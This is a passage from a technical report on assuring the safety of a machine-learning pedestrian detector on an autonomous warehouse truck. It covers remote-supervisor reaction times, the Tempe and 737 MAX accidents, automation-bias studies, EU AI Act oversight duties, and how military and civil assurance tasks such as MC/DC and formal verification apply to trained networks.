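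| Notice | He looks at the right screen | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Understand | He recognises a person in the truck's path | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Decide | He chooses to stop the truck | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Act | He presses the button and the command reaches the truck | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Stop | The brakes respond and the truck halts | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Total | | 5.5 | 10.0 |

The picker must therefore be visible from at least 10 metres away, and that distance includes no safety margin. If she steps out 4 metres ahead, the truck reaches her after 2 seconds, while the supervisor is still working out what he sees. To stop within 4 metres, the truck would have to travel at no more than about 0.85 metres per second.

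The warning is also a problem, because the network can't trigger it for a picker it has missed. A separate sensor could trigger it, but a sensor that reliably detects people in the truck's path could apply the brakes itself and save 4 seconds. Warning the operator instead makes sense mainly when the sensor raises too many false alarms to control the brakes, and those false alarms would use up their attention.

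Without a warning, the operator has to find the danger by watching. Suppose he supervises ten trucks, looking at each screen for 2 seconds in turn, and pickers are visible from 20 metres. The truck then has 9 seconds before it must start braking. The operator needs 3 seconds once he looks at the screen, so he has to look within 6 seconds of the picker's appearance. With a 20-second cycle, he has about a 40% chance of doing so. He would therefore miss about 60% of the network's failures even if he made no other mistakes.

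### Measured takeover times

Researchers have measured reaction times in cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on the subject. They define takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking input. If a remote supervisor responded as quickly, and the link added half a second, the truck would need the following viewing distances:

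| Measured takeover time | Conditions | Viewing distance for the truck (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.14 s, average | 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers | 5.3 |
| 2.72 s, average of study means | 520 cases from the research literature | 8.4 |
| 3.66 s, mean | Young drivers on the phone in dense traffic at 120 km/h, with an audible request | 10.3 |
| 6.7 s, slowest driver | 100 km/h with 10 seconds' warning; the median was 3.5 s | 16.4 |

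A safety case should use the slow end of the range of driver takeover times. Liang and colleagues report that these times are typically skewed, with some drivers taking much longer than average. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used mean times from a large set of experiments. Only one mean exceeded 8.7 seconds, but some individual drivers could have been far slower.

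The driver's first input is also only the start of a safe manoeuvre. Across a selection of studies, Liang and colleagues calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and found that researchers recommended an average buffer of another 6 seconds. Drivers may treat a very early request to take over as a false alarm, so more warning is not always better.

Most of these drivers had advantages that the truck's supervisor lacks. The car alerted them when they needed to act, and they often knew an alert would come. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), 37 participants had a countdown showing the 4, 8 or 12 seconds left. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers who were more aware of the situation looked back at the road and switched modes sooner. A supervisor who has been watching another truck starts with little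 such awareness. According to *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a remote operator also can't feel the forces on the vehicle or hear its surroundings.

Remote operation of cars therefore usually begins after the danger has passed. The experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who receives a notification, assesses the situation, and takes over once the vehicle has reached a safe state. One expert stressed that the work is profitable only if operators use their waiting time for other tasks, such as monitoring the fleet, but this conflicts with the need for spare attention.

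In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how well people can divide their attention. Twenty-three participants guided between one and four simulated cars through roadworks, with 120 seconds to resolve all the requests. They could handle several requests, but their performance declined, and pilot tests had shown that four at once were highly demanding. The simulation left out communication delays.

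Colley and colleagues also cite earlier researchers who consider remote takeover safe only below 10 miles per hour or after the vehicle has pulled over. The truck travels at about 4.5 miles per hour, which is below that limit. It still fails the time budget at 4 metres, because people in an aisle are much closer to a vehicle than most people on a road.

### Human-error probabilities

Even with enough time, a supervisor sometimes fails to act. Safety engineers estimate how often from published tables. The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, which Williams proposed in 1986, gives nominal error probabilities for types of task and multiplies them for poor conditions. Some of its values are:

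| Type of task | Nominal probability of error |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar task done at speed, with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
| Complex task needing much understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple task done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised, rapid task needing little skill | 0.02 |

Pressing a stop button while watching several screens probably belongs in the third row. If the network misses a person once in 100 hours and the supervisor fails 9% of the time, the truck hits someone about once in 1,100 hours, or every six or seven weeks of continuous running. That is 90 times the rate with a scanner that fails once in 1,000 demands. Both rates assume that no single cause makes the network and its backup fail together.

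A shortage of time can multiply the probability by up to 11, which would bring it to 0.99. The supervisor with a picker 4 metres ahead is short of time, so the table and the time budget both show that he provides almost no protection.

The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (Swain and Guttmann, 1983), written for nuclear plants, gives similar results for control-room staff who must diagnose an abnormal event. Its nominal probability of failure is 1 within the first minute, 0.1 after 10 minutes and 0.001 after 30 minutes. These figures are too pessimistic for the truck, because recognising a person on a screen is much easier than diagnosing a reactor fault. They also rest largely on expert judgement. Even so, a person approaches the scanner's assumed reliability only when given half an hour, which is reasonable for a slow chemical process but far too long for a moving vehicle.

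### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported its investigation of the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, and one safety driver sat behind the wheel.

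The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. The system classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it could not predict that she was crossing the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross the road outside a crosswalk.

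The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any braking, both to avoid reacting to false alarms and to give the driver time to take over. But the system gave her no warning during that second. It sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before impact, and she took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

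The driver had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She had spent about a third of the trip looking down and looked up about a second before the collision. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Volvo equipped the car with automatic emergency braking, but Uber's installation disabled it whenever the automated system was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Although these were the manufacturer's own simulations, they suggest that Uber had disabled a more dependable safeguard than the human operator it relied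 on.

The driver nominally met three of the four conditions. She could see the road directly, she could brake and steer, and she would probably have had time to do so. She did not meet the fourth, which was paying attention, and Uber had done little to ensure that she would. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one. It had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely checked the recordings. The safety board named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors.

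If a hazard had appeared at a random moment in that trip, there would have been about one chance in three that she was looking down. Nobody could have learned this from a table of error probabilities, because those probabilities apply to a person who is doing the job. A developer who wants to claim credit for safety drivers has to measure how much of the time they watch the road.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

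Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. The software involved, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), contained no machine learning, but the case is relevant because Boeing's hazard rating relied on how pilots would respond.

MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed that the nose was pitched too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. A single activation could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, at about 0.27 degrees per second. The pilot could stop it with the trim switches on the control column, but it could start again five seconds later.

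Boeing rated an unintended activation in normal flight as Major because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it promptly. The rating therefore already took the crew's response into account, as in the aircraft scheme described earlier. A more severe rating would have made relying on one sensor harder to justify.

According to *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (majority staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), Boeing recorded in a company document that pilots typically reacted in about 4 seconds and that a reaction slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic. MCAS moves the stabiliser by about 1.1 degrees in 4 seconds and by the full 2.5 degrees in a little over 9. A delay of about 6 seconds beyond the typical reaction time could therefore turn a manageable failure into a fatal one.

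On Flight 610, the left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. The faulty reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The pilots' manuals did not mention MCAS. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who applied less correction, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

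The US safety board examined Boeing's assumption about pilots in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple Alerts and Indications on Pilot Performance* (2019). In Boeing's simulator tests, the stabiliser moved without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would cause, so the test pilots had a much easier task than the crew of Flight 610. Indonesia's investigators similarly found in their final report that the assumptions about pilots followed industry guidelines but were wrong.

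The sensor fault was a common cause because it both made the software act dangerously and overloaded the people who were supposed to correct it. The Ethiopian crew knew more, because Boeing and the regulator had issued instructions after the first crash. They correctly followed the instruction to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, but the air loads at high speed then prevented them from turning the manual trim wheel. After they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

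Before the aircraft returned to service, the US Federal Aviation Administration required MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once per event. It also limited the system's authority so that pilots could always overcome it with the control column. These changes give pilots more time to respond and reduce how often they need to intervene.

### Experiments on over-reliance

The pilots had to fight the automation, but in other systems people fail because they trust it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave 80 students a simulated flying task. On events that the automated aid failed to report, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. Both groups could see the same instruments. This resembles the truck's most dangerous failure, in which the network reports an empty aisle and the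 supervisor could have seen the picker if he had looked.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every experience level classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists got 20% right and very experienced ones got 46%.

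Recent work with language models finds the same pattern. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had been trained to use AI and check its advice, and who were free to ignore it. One group saw correct advice on six cases, and the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Average diagnostic scores were 85% and 73%, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only the three altered cases, they lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

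*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on reasoning problems with 1,372 participants in total. In the first, compared with working alone, access to an AI assistant raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the assistant was right and lowered it by 15 points when it was wrong. The assistant could still be useful overall, but a safety assessor is interested in the cases where it is wrong.

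None of these experiments involved stopping a moving machine, and the AI advice in them was wrong far more often than a useful product's would be. Rarer errors might make people even less watchful, though these studies do not test that. A developer should measure the supervisor's performance with the network's output on screen, because the supervisor may perform much better without it.

Long-term use of AI may also weaken the skills that a human backup needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared 1,443 non-randomised examinations from the two periods, so other changes could explain part of the fall.

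### The case for keeping a person

Participants at a 2021 University of Maryland workshop, reported in ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, called the operator the most important asset in the human-machine system and argued that removing people would make such systems less effective. This was expert opinion, but operators have prevented disasters that designers had not planned for.

The day before Lion Air Flight 610, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. With a third pilot in the cockpit, the crew cut electrical power to the stabiliser and completed the flight to Jakarta. No automatic safeguard would have saved them. The crew of Flight 610 faced the same fault but did not find the same solution, so the two flights show that human judgement is valuable but varies greatly. The first crew's success also hid the danger, because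 their report left out important details and the airline kept the aircraft in service.

In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of five American missiles was false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. He used knowledge the warning system lacked, and he had minutes to think, while the truck's supervisor has seconds.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. A warehouse supervisor is therefore more useful for deciding whether an injured person is lying under a tarpaulin than for spotting people in thousands of ordinary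 images.

Accountability is another reason to keep a person in charge. Someone with real authority can explain a decision, refuse an improper instruction and answer for the result. But a person without the time or information to intervene can take the blame for a design they could not control. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

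### Designs that make supervision work

The most useful change is to give people decisions that can wait. *MIL-STD-46855A*, a US military standard on human engineering, tells designers to minimise decisions made under uncertainty, time pressure or heavy workload. On the truck, the scanner could trigger the emergency stop and the supervisor could decide when it is safe to restart. The truck stays in its safe state while he looks around, so a slow decision only delays the restart.

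Car companies already use a similar division. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes remote assistance, in which a person guides a vehicle that has stopped or reached another low-risk condition, and mentions a team of 70 operators on duty at any time. It warns that the vehicle must interpret their guidance safely and unambiguously. In the warehouse, too, "go ahead" might mean one metre or the whole aisle, so the supervisor should select a path and a distance. The scanner should remain active while the truck moves.

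Developers can also test the supervisor continually. They could mix staged recordings of people in the aisle into his normal video and count how many he catches. If he catches all of 300, they can claim with 95% confidence that he misses no more than about 1% of similar cases. The recordings must arrive without warning and at busy times, or he will be more attentive during the test than he usually is. Larwood and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in how operators accept advice. A supervisor who approves every request within half a second is probably not checking them.

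*Application of the Human Readiness Levels to AI Intensive Systems* (Yalim and Handley, 2025) adapts a nine-level scale that rates how ready a system is for its users. Level 7 requires tests in the operational environment with the actual hardware and software and with representative users. For the truck, this would mean testing with ordinary warehouse staff on a night shift instead of the engineers who designed the display. The paper illustrates the scale with a program that ranks maintenance jobs, so it provides a plan for testing but no evidence that the plan prevents accidents.

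When a person must act quickly, the system can adjust its warning to that person. Liang and colleagues propose predicting each driver's takeover time from signals such as gaze and traffic density, then adding a buffer. The proposal still needs testing, and a prediction that was too short would leave drivers unprotected when they most needed protection. A truck could more simply slow down whenever its supervisor looks away.

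### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Providers can build them into the product or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

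- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect anomalies
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must also separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations using high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

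These duties cover much of what a supervisor needs, but Article 14 sets no reaction time, staffing level or error rate. A company could provide a working stop button and thorough training and still leave the supervisor only 2 seconds to prevent a collision. An assessor would therefore need separate evidence before giving the supervisor credit under any of the safety standards.

The requirements were due to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Which date applies to the warehouse truck, if either does, depends on how those product rules classify its detection function.

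## Carrying out the tasks a category demands for a learned function

A scanner or a well-placed supervisor can move the truck's camera network to a less demanding index. But if a failure could kill someone, the developers can rarely justify anything less demanding than index 2, and they must still do the analyses and tests that the index requires. Engineers designed most of those tasks for programs whose instructions a reviewer can read. For a trained network, the developers must work out which tasks still produce evidence and what to do in place of the others.

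### What each index requires

MIL-STD-882E describes the work for each index in one sentence. The JS-SSA guide expands these sentences into a long list of tasks and marks which indices require each one. Each row in the table below adds to the rows above it. Index 5 requires no safety-specific work.

| Index | Requirement in MIL-STD-882E | Examples of tasks the guide adds at this index |
|---|---|---|
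| 4 | Safety-specific testing | Trace safety requirements to hazards and to the design; run unit tests; test failure modes |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, and in-depth safety-specific testing | Review the requirements for completeness; trace code to requirements; run every statement at least once in testing |
| 2 | Analysis of design as well | Test conditions and decisions both ways; test abnormal inputs; keep critical software apart from less critical software; check simulations against real hardware |
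| 1 | Analysis of code as well | Achieve MC/DC, a stricter test of the conditions in code; walk through the code in detail; confirm that every variable and statement has a predefined behaviour |

The buyer and the developer may tailor the guide's list if they record their reasons and the buyer approves. JS-SSA recommends changing which indices require a task before changing the task's wording. It also warns that a programme will probably miss the services' safety requirements if the contract does not define the developer's safety tasks.

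### The price of unfinished tasks

The standard does not forbid a programme from fielding software with unfinished tasks. Instead, its Table VI fixes the level of risk that the programme must record:

| Index of the unfinished tasks | Risk the programme must record | Official who can accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | The military service's acquisition executive |
| 2 | Serious | The program executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
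| 3 | Medium | The programme manager |
| 4 | Low | The programme manager |

If the programme manager decides not to pay for the missing tasks, the risk must be accepted before the system exposes people to the hazard. A representative of the users must also agree to a High or Serious risk. The officials listed in the table are those named in an acquisition instruction that applied when the department issued the standard in 2012. The current text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), refers to the "applicable" instructions in the department's 5000 series, so the programme manager should check which one governs the programme.

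Suppose the Army buys the large truck for a supply depot. With one scanner, the detection function is at index 1, and if its developers cannot analyse the network's code, the Army must record a High risk. If redundant devices justify index 2, unfinished tasks would count as a Serious risk, which a less senior official can accept.

Under Table VI, one missing task has the same effect as twenty. The table also covers tasks that are "unspecified", so a programme can't avoid the rule by leaving a task out of the contract. Finishing every task does not by itself make the risk Low, because the results feed into the ordinary risk assessment, where a possible death counts as at least a Medium risk even if engineers judge it extremely unlikely.

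### Which tasks still work for a network

Much of the truck's detection function is conventional code. One program resizes each camera image, another applies the trained weights to it, and a third commands the brakes. All the tasks in the guide, including those for index 1, can be applied to this code, and they can find dangerous mistakes. If the resizing program swapped red and blue, the network would receive images with colours unlike those in its training data, and it might miss people without triggering a fault alarm. JS-SSA's code-review questions about multi-core processors and shared data are also relevant to the parallel chips that networks usually run on.

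The trained weights are harder to fit into the list:

| Task | Status for the trained weights | Truck example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace requirements to hazards | Carries over | "Detect crouching people" traces to the hazard of running one over |
| Check simulations against reality | Carries over | Compare computer-generated aisles with photographs of real ones |
| Review requirements for completeness | Changes | The requirement needs a detection rate, a distance and a list of conditions |
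| Test abnormal inputs | Changes | Smeared, frozen and overexposed images join the usual out-of-range numbers |
| Retest after a change | Changes | Any retraining calls for the whole set of tests |
| Separate critical from less critical software | Works only outside the network | One network that finds people and counts pallets may use the same weights for both |
| Trace code to requirements | Loses its meaning | No weight corresponds to "crouching" |
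| Measure code coverage | Loses its meaning | A few images can run almost every line |
| Walk through the code and look for dead code | Loses its meaning | A reviewer cannot tell what a weight of 0.37 is for |

Retesting takes more work for a learned function because nobody can confine a change to one part of the network's behaviour. In conventional software, a programmer who corrects the rule for stopping distance can often show that the steering code is unaffected. If the truck's developers add pictures of crouching pickers and retrain the network, nearly every weight may change, and the network may start to miss people in yellow coats it used to detect. The guide already requires full retesting of updated safety functions from index 3 upwards, so this task remains useful. But if the developers keep moving failed test images into the training set, they also need new test images, or the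 tests will show only that the network has learned the old ones.

Developers can replace some of the lost traceability by tracing requirements to data. For the crouching requirement, they can list the training pictures that show crouching people and keep a separate set of such pictures for testing. A reviewer can then see whether the developers tried to train and test the behaviour, but not whether the network learned it for the right reason.

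Nagy and Sivapragasam adapt the analysis of interfaces in a similar way. For each data connection to the network, engineers consider whether corrupted data would require more training, whether it should affect the choice of algorithm, and whether they can find or create enough realistic examples of the corruption. If a loose camera cable occasionally blanked the bottom third of the image, the truck's developers would have to decide whether to train the network on such images or detect the fault separately and stop the truck. The second option is simpler, and engineers can test it with ordinary methods.

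### Why MC/DC says little about weights

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. A decision in a program may depend on several conditions, each true or false. To achieve MC/DC, testers must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the truck's program brakes if the network reports a person and the nearest object is within 4 metres, or if the supervisor has pressed the stop button. Four tests are enough:

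| Test | Person reported | Object within 4 m | Stop pressed | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Brake |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Continue |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Continue |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Brake |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the network reports a person, so they show that this condition affects whether the truck brakes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for distance, and tests 3 and 4 for the stop button. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the truck would brake in test 2, and the testers would find the mistake. MC/DC is useful here because the program's logic is in its conditions.

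A network's logic is mostly in its weights. Imagine a tiny detector with two inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1: an object's contrast with the background, c, and its apparent height, h. The detector multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, subtracts 1, and reports a person if the score is above zero. Two training runs might produce different weights:

| Scene | c | h | Score, first run (2c + h − 1) | Score, second run (c + 3h − 1) |
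|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picker standing in a bright vest | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Empty aisle | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Picker crouching in dark overalls | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The program contains one condition, whether the score is above zero. The first two scenes make it true and then false, so they achieve full MC/DC for both sets of weights. The two detectors have identical code and coverage, but because their weights differ, the first misses the crouching picker and the second finds her.

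Some researchers measure coverage inside the network instead, for example by counting how many of its neurons the tests have switched on and off. This shows whether the tests exercised the network in varied ways, but not whether its answers were right. In the tiny detector, the same two scenes switch the only neuron on and off, but the first set of weights still fails on the third scene.

### The Navy argument for reducing autonomy

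Nagy and Sivapragasam judge that full rigour is probably impossible at index 1 because current methods of analysis cannot give engineers the understanding of a trained network that code review and automated measures such as MC/DC give them of conventional software. Testing every input instead would take far too long, even for small systems. A black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible versions. Because index 1 requires code analysis, they advise developers to aim for control category 3, and so index 2, for a potentially fatal hazard unless new techniques emerge.

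The word "impossible" is too strong if taken literally. Developers can achieve MC/DC on the program that runs the network, as the tiny detector shows, and report the code analysis as complete, but the report would contain almost no evidence about whether the truck detects people.

The same difficulty remains at index 2, which weakens the case for treating that index as the solution. The guide still requires condition and decision coverage there, and the standard still requires design analysis. Nagy and Sivapragasam list as an open question what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of a network that even its developer barely understands. Moving the truck from index 1 to index 2 removes one unhelpful task but does not improve anyone's understanding of the network.

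Reducing autonomy is still good advice, because category 3 requires redundant, independent devices that can prevent the collision when the network is wrong. Those devices make the truck safer even if the developers cannot finish the code analysis. The substitutes that several organisations now offer for the missing tasks determine whether developers can also produce useful evidence about the network itself.

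### Substitutes for code analysis

The proposed substitutes broadly agree that developers should control and check a learned function's requirements, data, training and surroundings as carefully as programmers control code. They differ more in how they adjust the work to the level of danger.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a UK-based professional network, sets objectives in SCSC-153B for three layers: the computation that turns an input into an output, the architecture that lets the system tolerate a wrong output, and the whole platform, such as the truck. An appendix illustrates how the work on the computation could grow with criticality. It lists about two dozen activities at the "Basic" level and about 80 at "Very High". At Basic, developers test that the network meets its requirements. At Very High, they also use formally documented test cases, have an independent party do the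 testing, and test both the network and the complete system.

The club says the Basic level might be enough when, for example, a high-integrity system monitors the learned function. This matches the civil rules that transfer the assurance burden to an interlock. The truck's network might then need only Basic activities if the scanner could stop the truck for everyone, but not while the scanner misses people leaning out above its beam.

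AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York. Developers start with the safety requirements of the whole system and work through six stages: defining the scope, setting requirements for the learned component, managing data, training, verifying the model and deploying it. At each stage they produce evidence and a written argument for why it is sufficient. AMLAS has no fixed list of tasks for each grade. A more dangerous function brings stricter system-level requirements, and developers must then provide and justify stronger evidence. This suits unusual systems, but two teams may disagree about how much evidence is enough.

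EASA calls its approach learning assurance. Aircraft developers define the operating conditions, show that the data are complete and representative, control the training, and verify the network both after training and after converting it to run on the aircraft's computer. As with conventional aircraft software, the work required depends on the assurance level. EASA's guidance also anticipates restrictions on learned components at levels A and B until the industry has more experience. EASA's position is therefore close to the Navy's, although EASA offers a detailed substitute for the missing analysis.

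For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 describes a life cycle for the data as well as for the AI system. Engineers specify, design, collect, verify and maintain a dataset, much as they would software. The standard accounts for criticality through the ASILs of the AI system's safety requirements.

*Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022), a Navy proposal, lists 14 tasks over five stages of development. CDRLs (contract data requirements lists) name the documents a contractor must deliver. The first three tasks cover the earlier questions of whether a function counts as AI, needs machine learning and needs to be autonomous. The others concern training data, measures of performance and hazard analysis. In one task, the Training Set Alignment Test, developers rank the features that should matter most for recognising each type of object, then use the ranking to judge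 the quality of the training set. For the truck, a human outline should rank well above the colour of a vest.

The number of tasks rises with the level, and level 1 is the most demanding. Counting a task once for every stage in which it applies gives these totals:

| Level | Stages with tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, algorithm design, coding, testing | 32 |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture, algorithm design, testing | 26 |
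| 3 | Requirements, architecture, testing | 18 |
| 4 | Requirements, testing | 14 |
| 5 | Requirements | 4 |

Moving from level 2 to level 1 adds a coding stage, just as index 1 adds code analysis. But its six tasks mostly revisit the training data, the performance measures and the hazard analysis, and none of them explains what the weights do. Nagy therefore gives developers useful work at the top level but does not solve the problem that led Nagy and Sivapragasam to call full rigour impossible.

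One task is to set aside randomly selected test data before training on the rest. This prevents developers from testing the network on images it was trained on, but a random sample has the same gaps as the collection it came from. Random selection can also split one video between the two sets, so that a test image is almost identical to a training image taken a tenth of a second earlier. For the truck, it would be better to test on images taken on different days, in different aisles and with different people from those in the training data.

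Little evidence supports the activity lists. Nagy's tasks come from the fictional delivery-robot project, whose mission planner sorted simulated cases with 17 attributes into five classes. The Safety Critical Systems Club reports that several projects have applied its objectives, but it still does not consider them "proven through use" and has less confidence in the appendix that scales the activities. Neither source offers a comparison showing that systems built this way have fewer accidents.

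### One objective at two levels

The club's objective COM1-3 is that the data capture the behaviour that developers want from the algorithm. Its activities could look like this for the truck:

| Activity | Basic | Very High | What the truck's developers might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document how the data relate to the operating conditions | Yes | Yes | Count the pictures for each type of lighting, clothing and posture |
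| Identify and check typical samples | Yes | Yes | Inspect ordinary pictures of people walking along aisles |
| Explore the data with experts in the field | No | Yes | Have experienced pickers point out situations that are missing |
| Identify and check outliers | No | Yes | Find pictures unlike the others and decide whether they belong |
| Check for rare but important events | No | Yes | Look for people who have fallen or are crouching in the dark |
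| Add data to protect against adversarial examples | No | Yes | Include images that someone has altered to fool the network |

At the Basic level, the developers might collect 12,000 pictures of people, taken at random times. Their table could list 240 pictures of crouching people, 1,200 of people in dark overalls and 120 taken under a broken lamp. The table has pictures for each condition, so it appears complete.

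The dangerous case combines crouching, dark overalls and broken lamps. If these occur independently in 2%, 10% and 1% of pictures, the expected number of pictures with all three is 12,000 × 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.24, and there is almost an 80% chance that the collection contains none. At the Very High level, the search for rare events should reveal this gap, and the developers could stage a few hundred such scenes.

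Even the longer list includes only the combinations someone thought of. Four types of lighting, five postures, four types of clothing and three degrees of concealment make 240 combinations, without counting wet floors or dirty lenses. The pickers' experience therefore matters more than the number of pictures, because they know which combinations actually occur.

### What formal verification can prove

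At the Very High level, the tasks also include formal methods, which use mathematics to prove a property for every input in a defined set. For example, suppose the tiny detector uses its first weights, and the contrast and height of the picker in the bright vest may each vary by up to 0.1. The lowest possible score is 2 × 0.8 + 0.7 − 1, or 1.3. That is above zero, so the detector finds her throughout the range, which testing could not fully check because it contains infinitely many inputs.

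The same calculation for the picker in dark overalls gives a highest possible score of 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.1, which proves that the detector always misses her within that range. But the engineers would learn this only if they thought to check her case.

In a larger network, many neurons output zero when their weighted sum is negative and pass the sum on when it is positive. If a range of inputs could lead to either result, the verification tool must check both. With 300 such neurons, there could be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Tools avoid checking most of them by calculating upper and lower limits for each neuron, but these limits become looser as the network gets deeper and the range of inputs gets wider.

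*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied such a tool to 45 experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each had 300 neurons in its hidden layers and five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speed of each aircraft. For example, the tool proved that 42 of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was directly ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. Because the inputs are physical quantities, an engineer can write the safety rule as a formula.

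The 2025 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verification tools, still used these small networks. It also included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, but the properties for VGG-16 are much narrower and cover small changes to the pixels of particular photographs. A tool might prove that the truck's network still detects a picker in one photograph when each pixel changes slightly, but the proof would not cover the next photograph, in which she has turned around.

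The main obstacle for the camera network is therefore stating the property, which a faster tool would not make easier. Nobody can write a formula that covers every arrangement of pixels showing a person, so developers can prove that the network is stable around the pictures they have, but not that it detects people. Proofs also usually treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the truck's chip rounds its results, so engineers must check that rounding cannot change the answer.

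This separates learned functions that the Navy argument treats alike. A small network that chooses the truck's speed from measured distance, load and floor friction could come with proofs covering every input in its range. Those proofs would establish more about its behaviour than MC/DC does about conventional code, and would give a buyer a strong reason to approve a replacement for that task at index 1. For the camera network, the Navy conclusion still holds. The available substitutes can show careful work and good measured performance, but none provides the understanding that code analysis was supposed to give.

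### Telling finished tasks from finished paperwork

Several of the substitute tasks are easy to complete without changing anything. Three of Nagy's 14 are discussions of best practice, and others have developers "discuss and document" a justification. In a longer paper of the same title (2022), Nagy calls confidence in the training data the "Achilles heel" of buying AI systems and proposes a separate AI development plan in the contract. Such a plan makes missing work easier to spot, but a reviewer still has to find out whether the work produced any knowledge.

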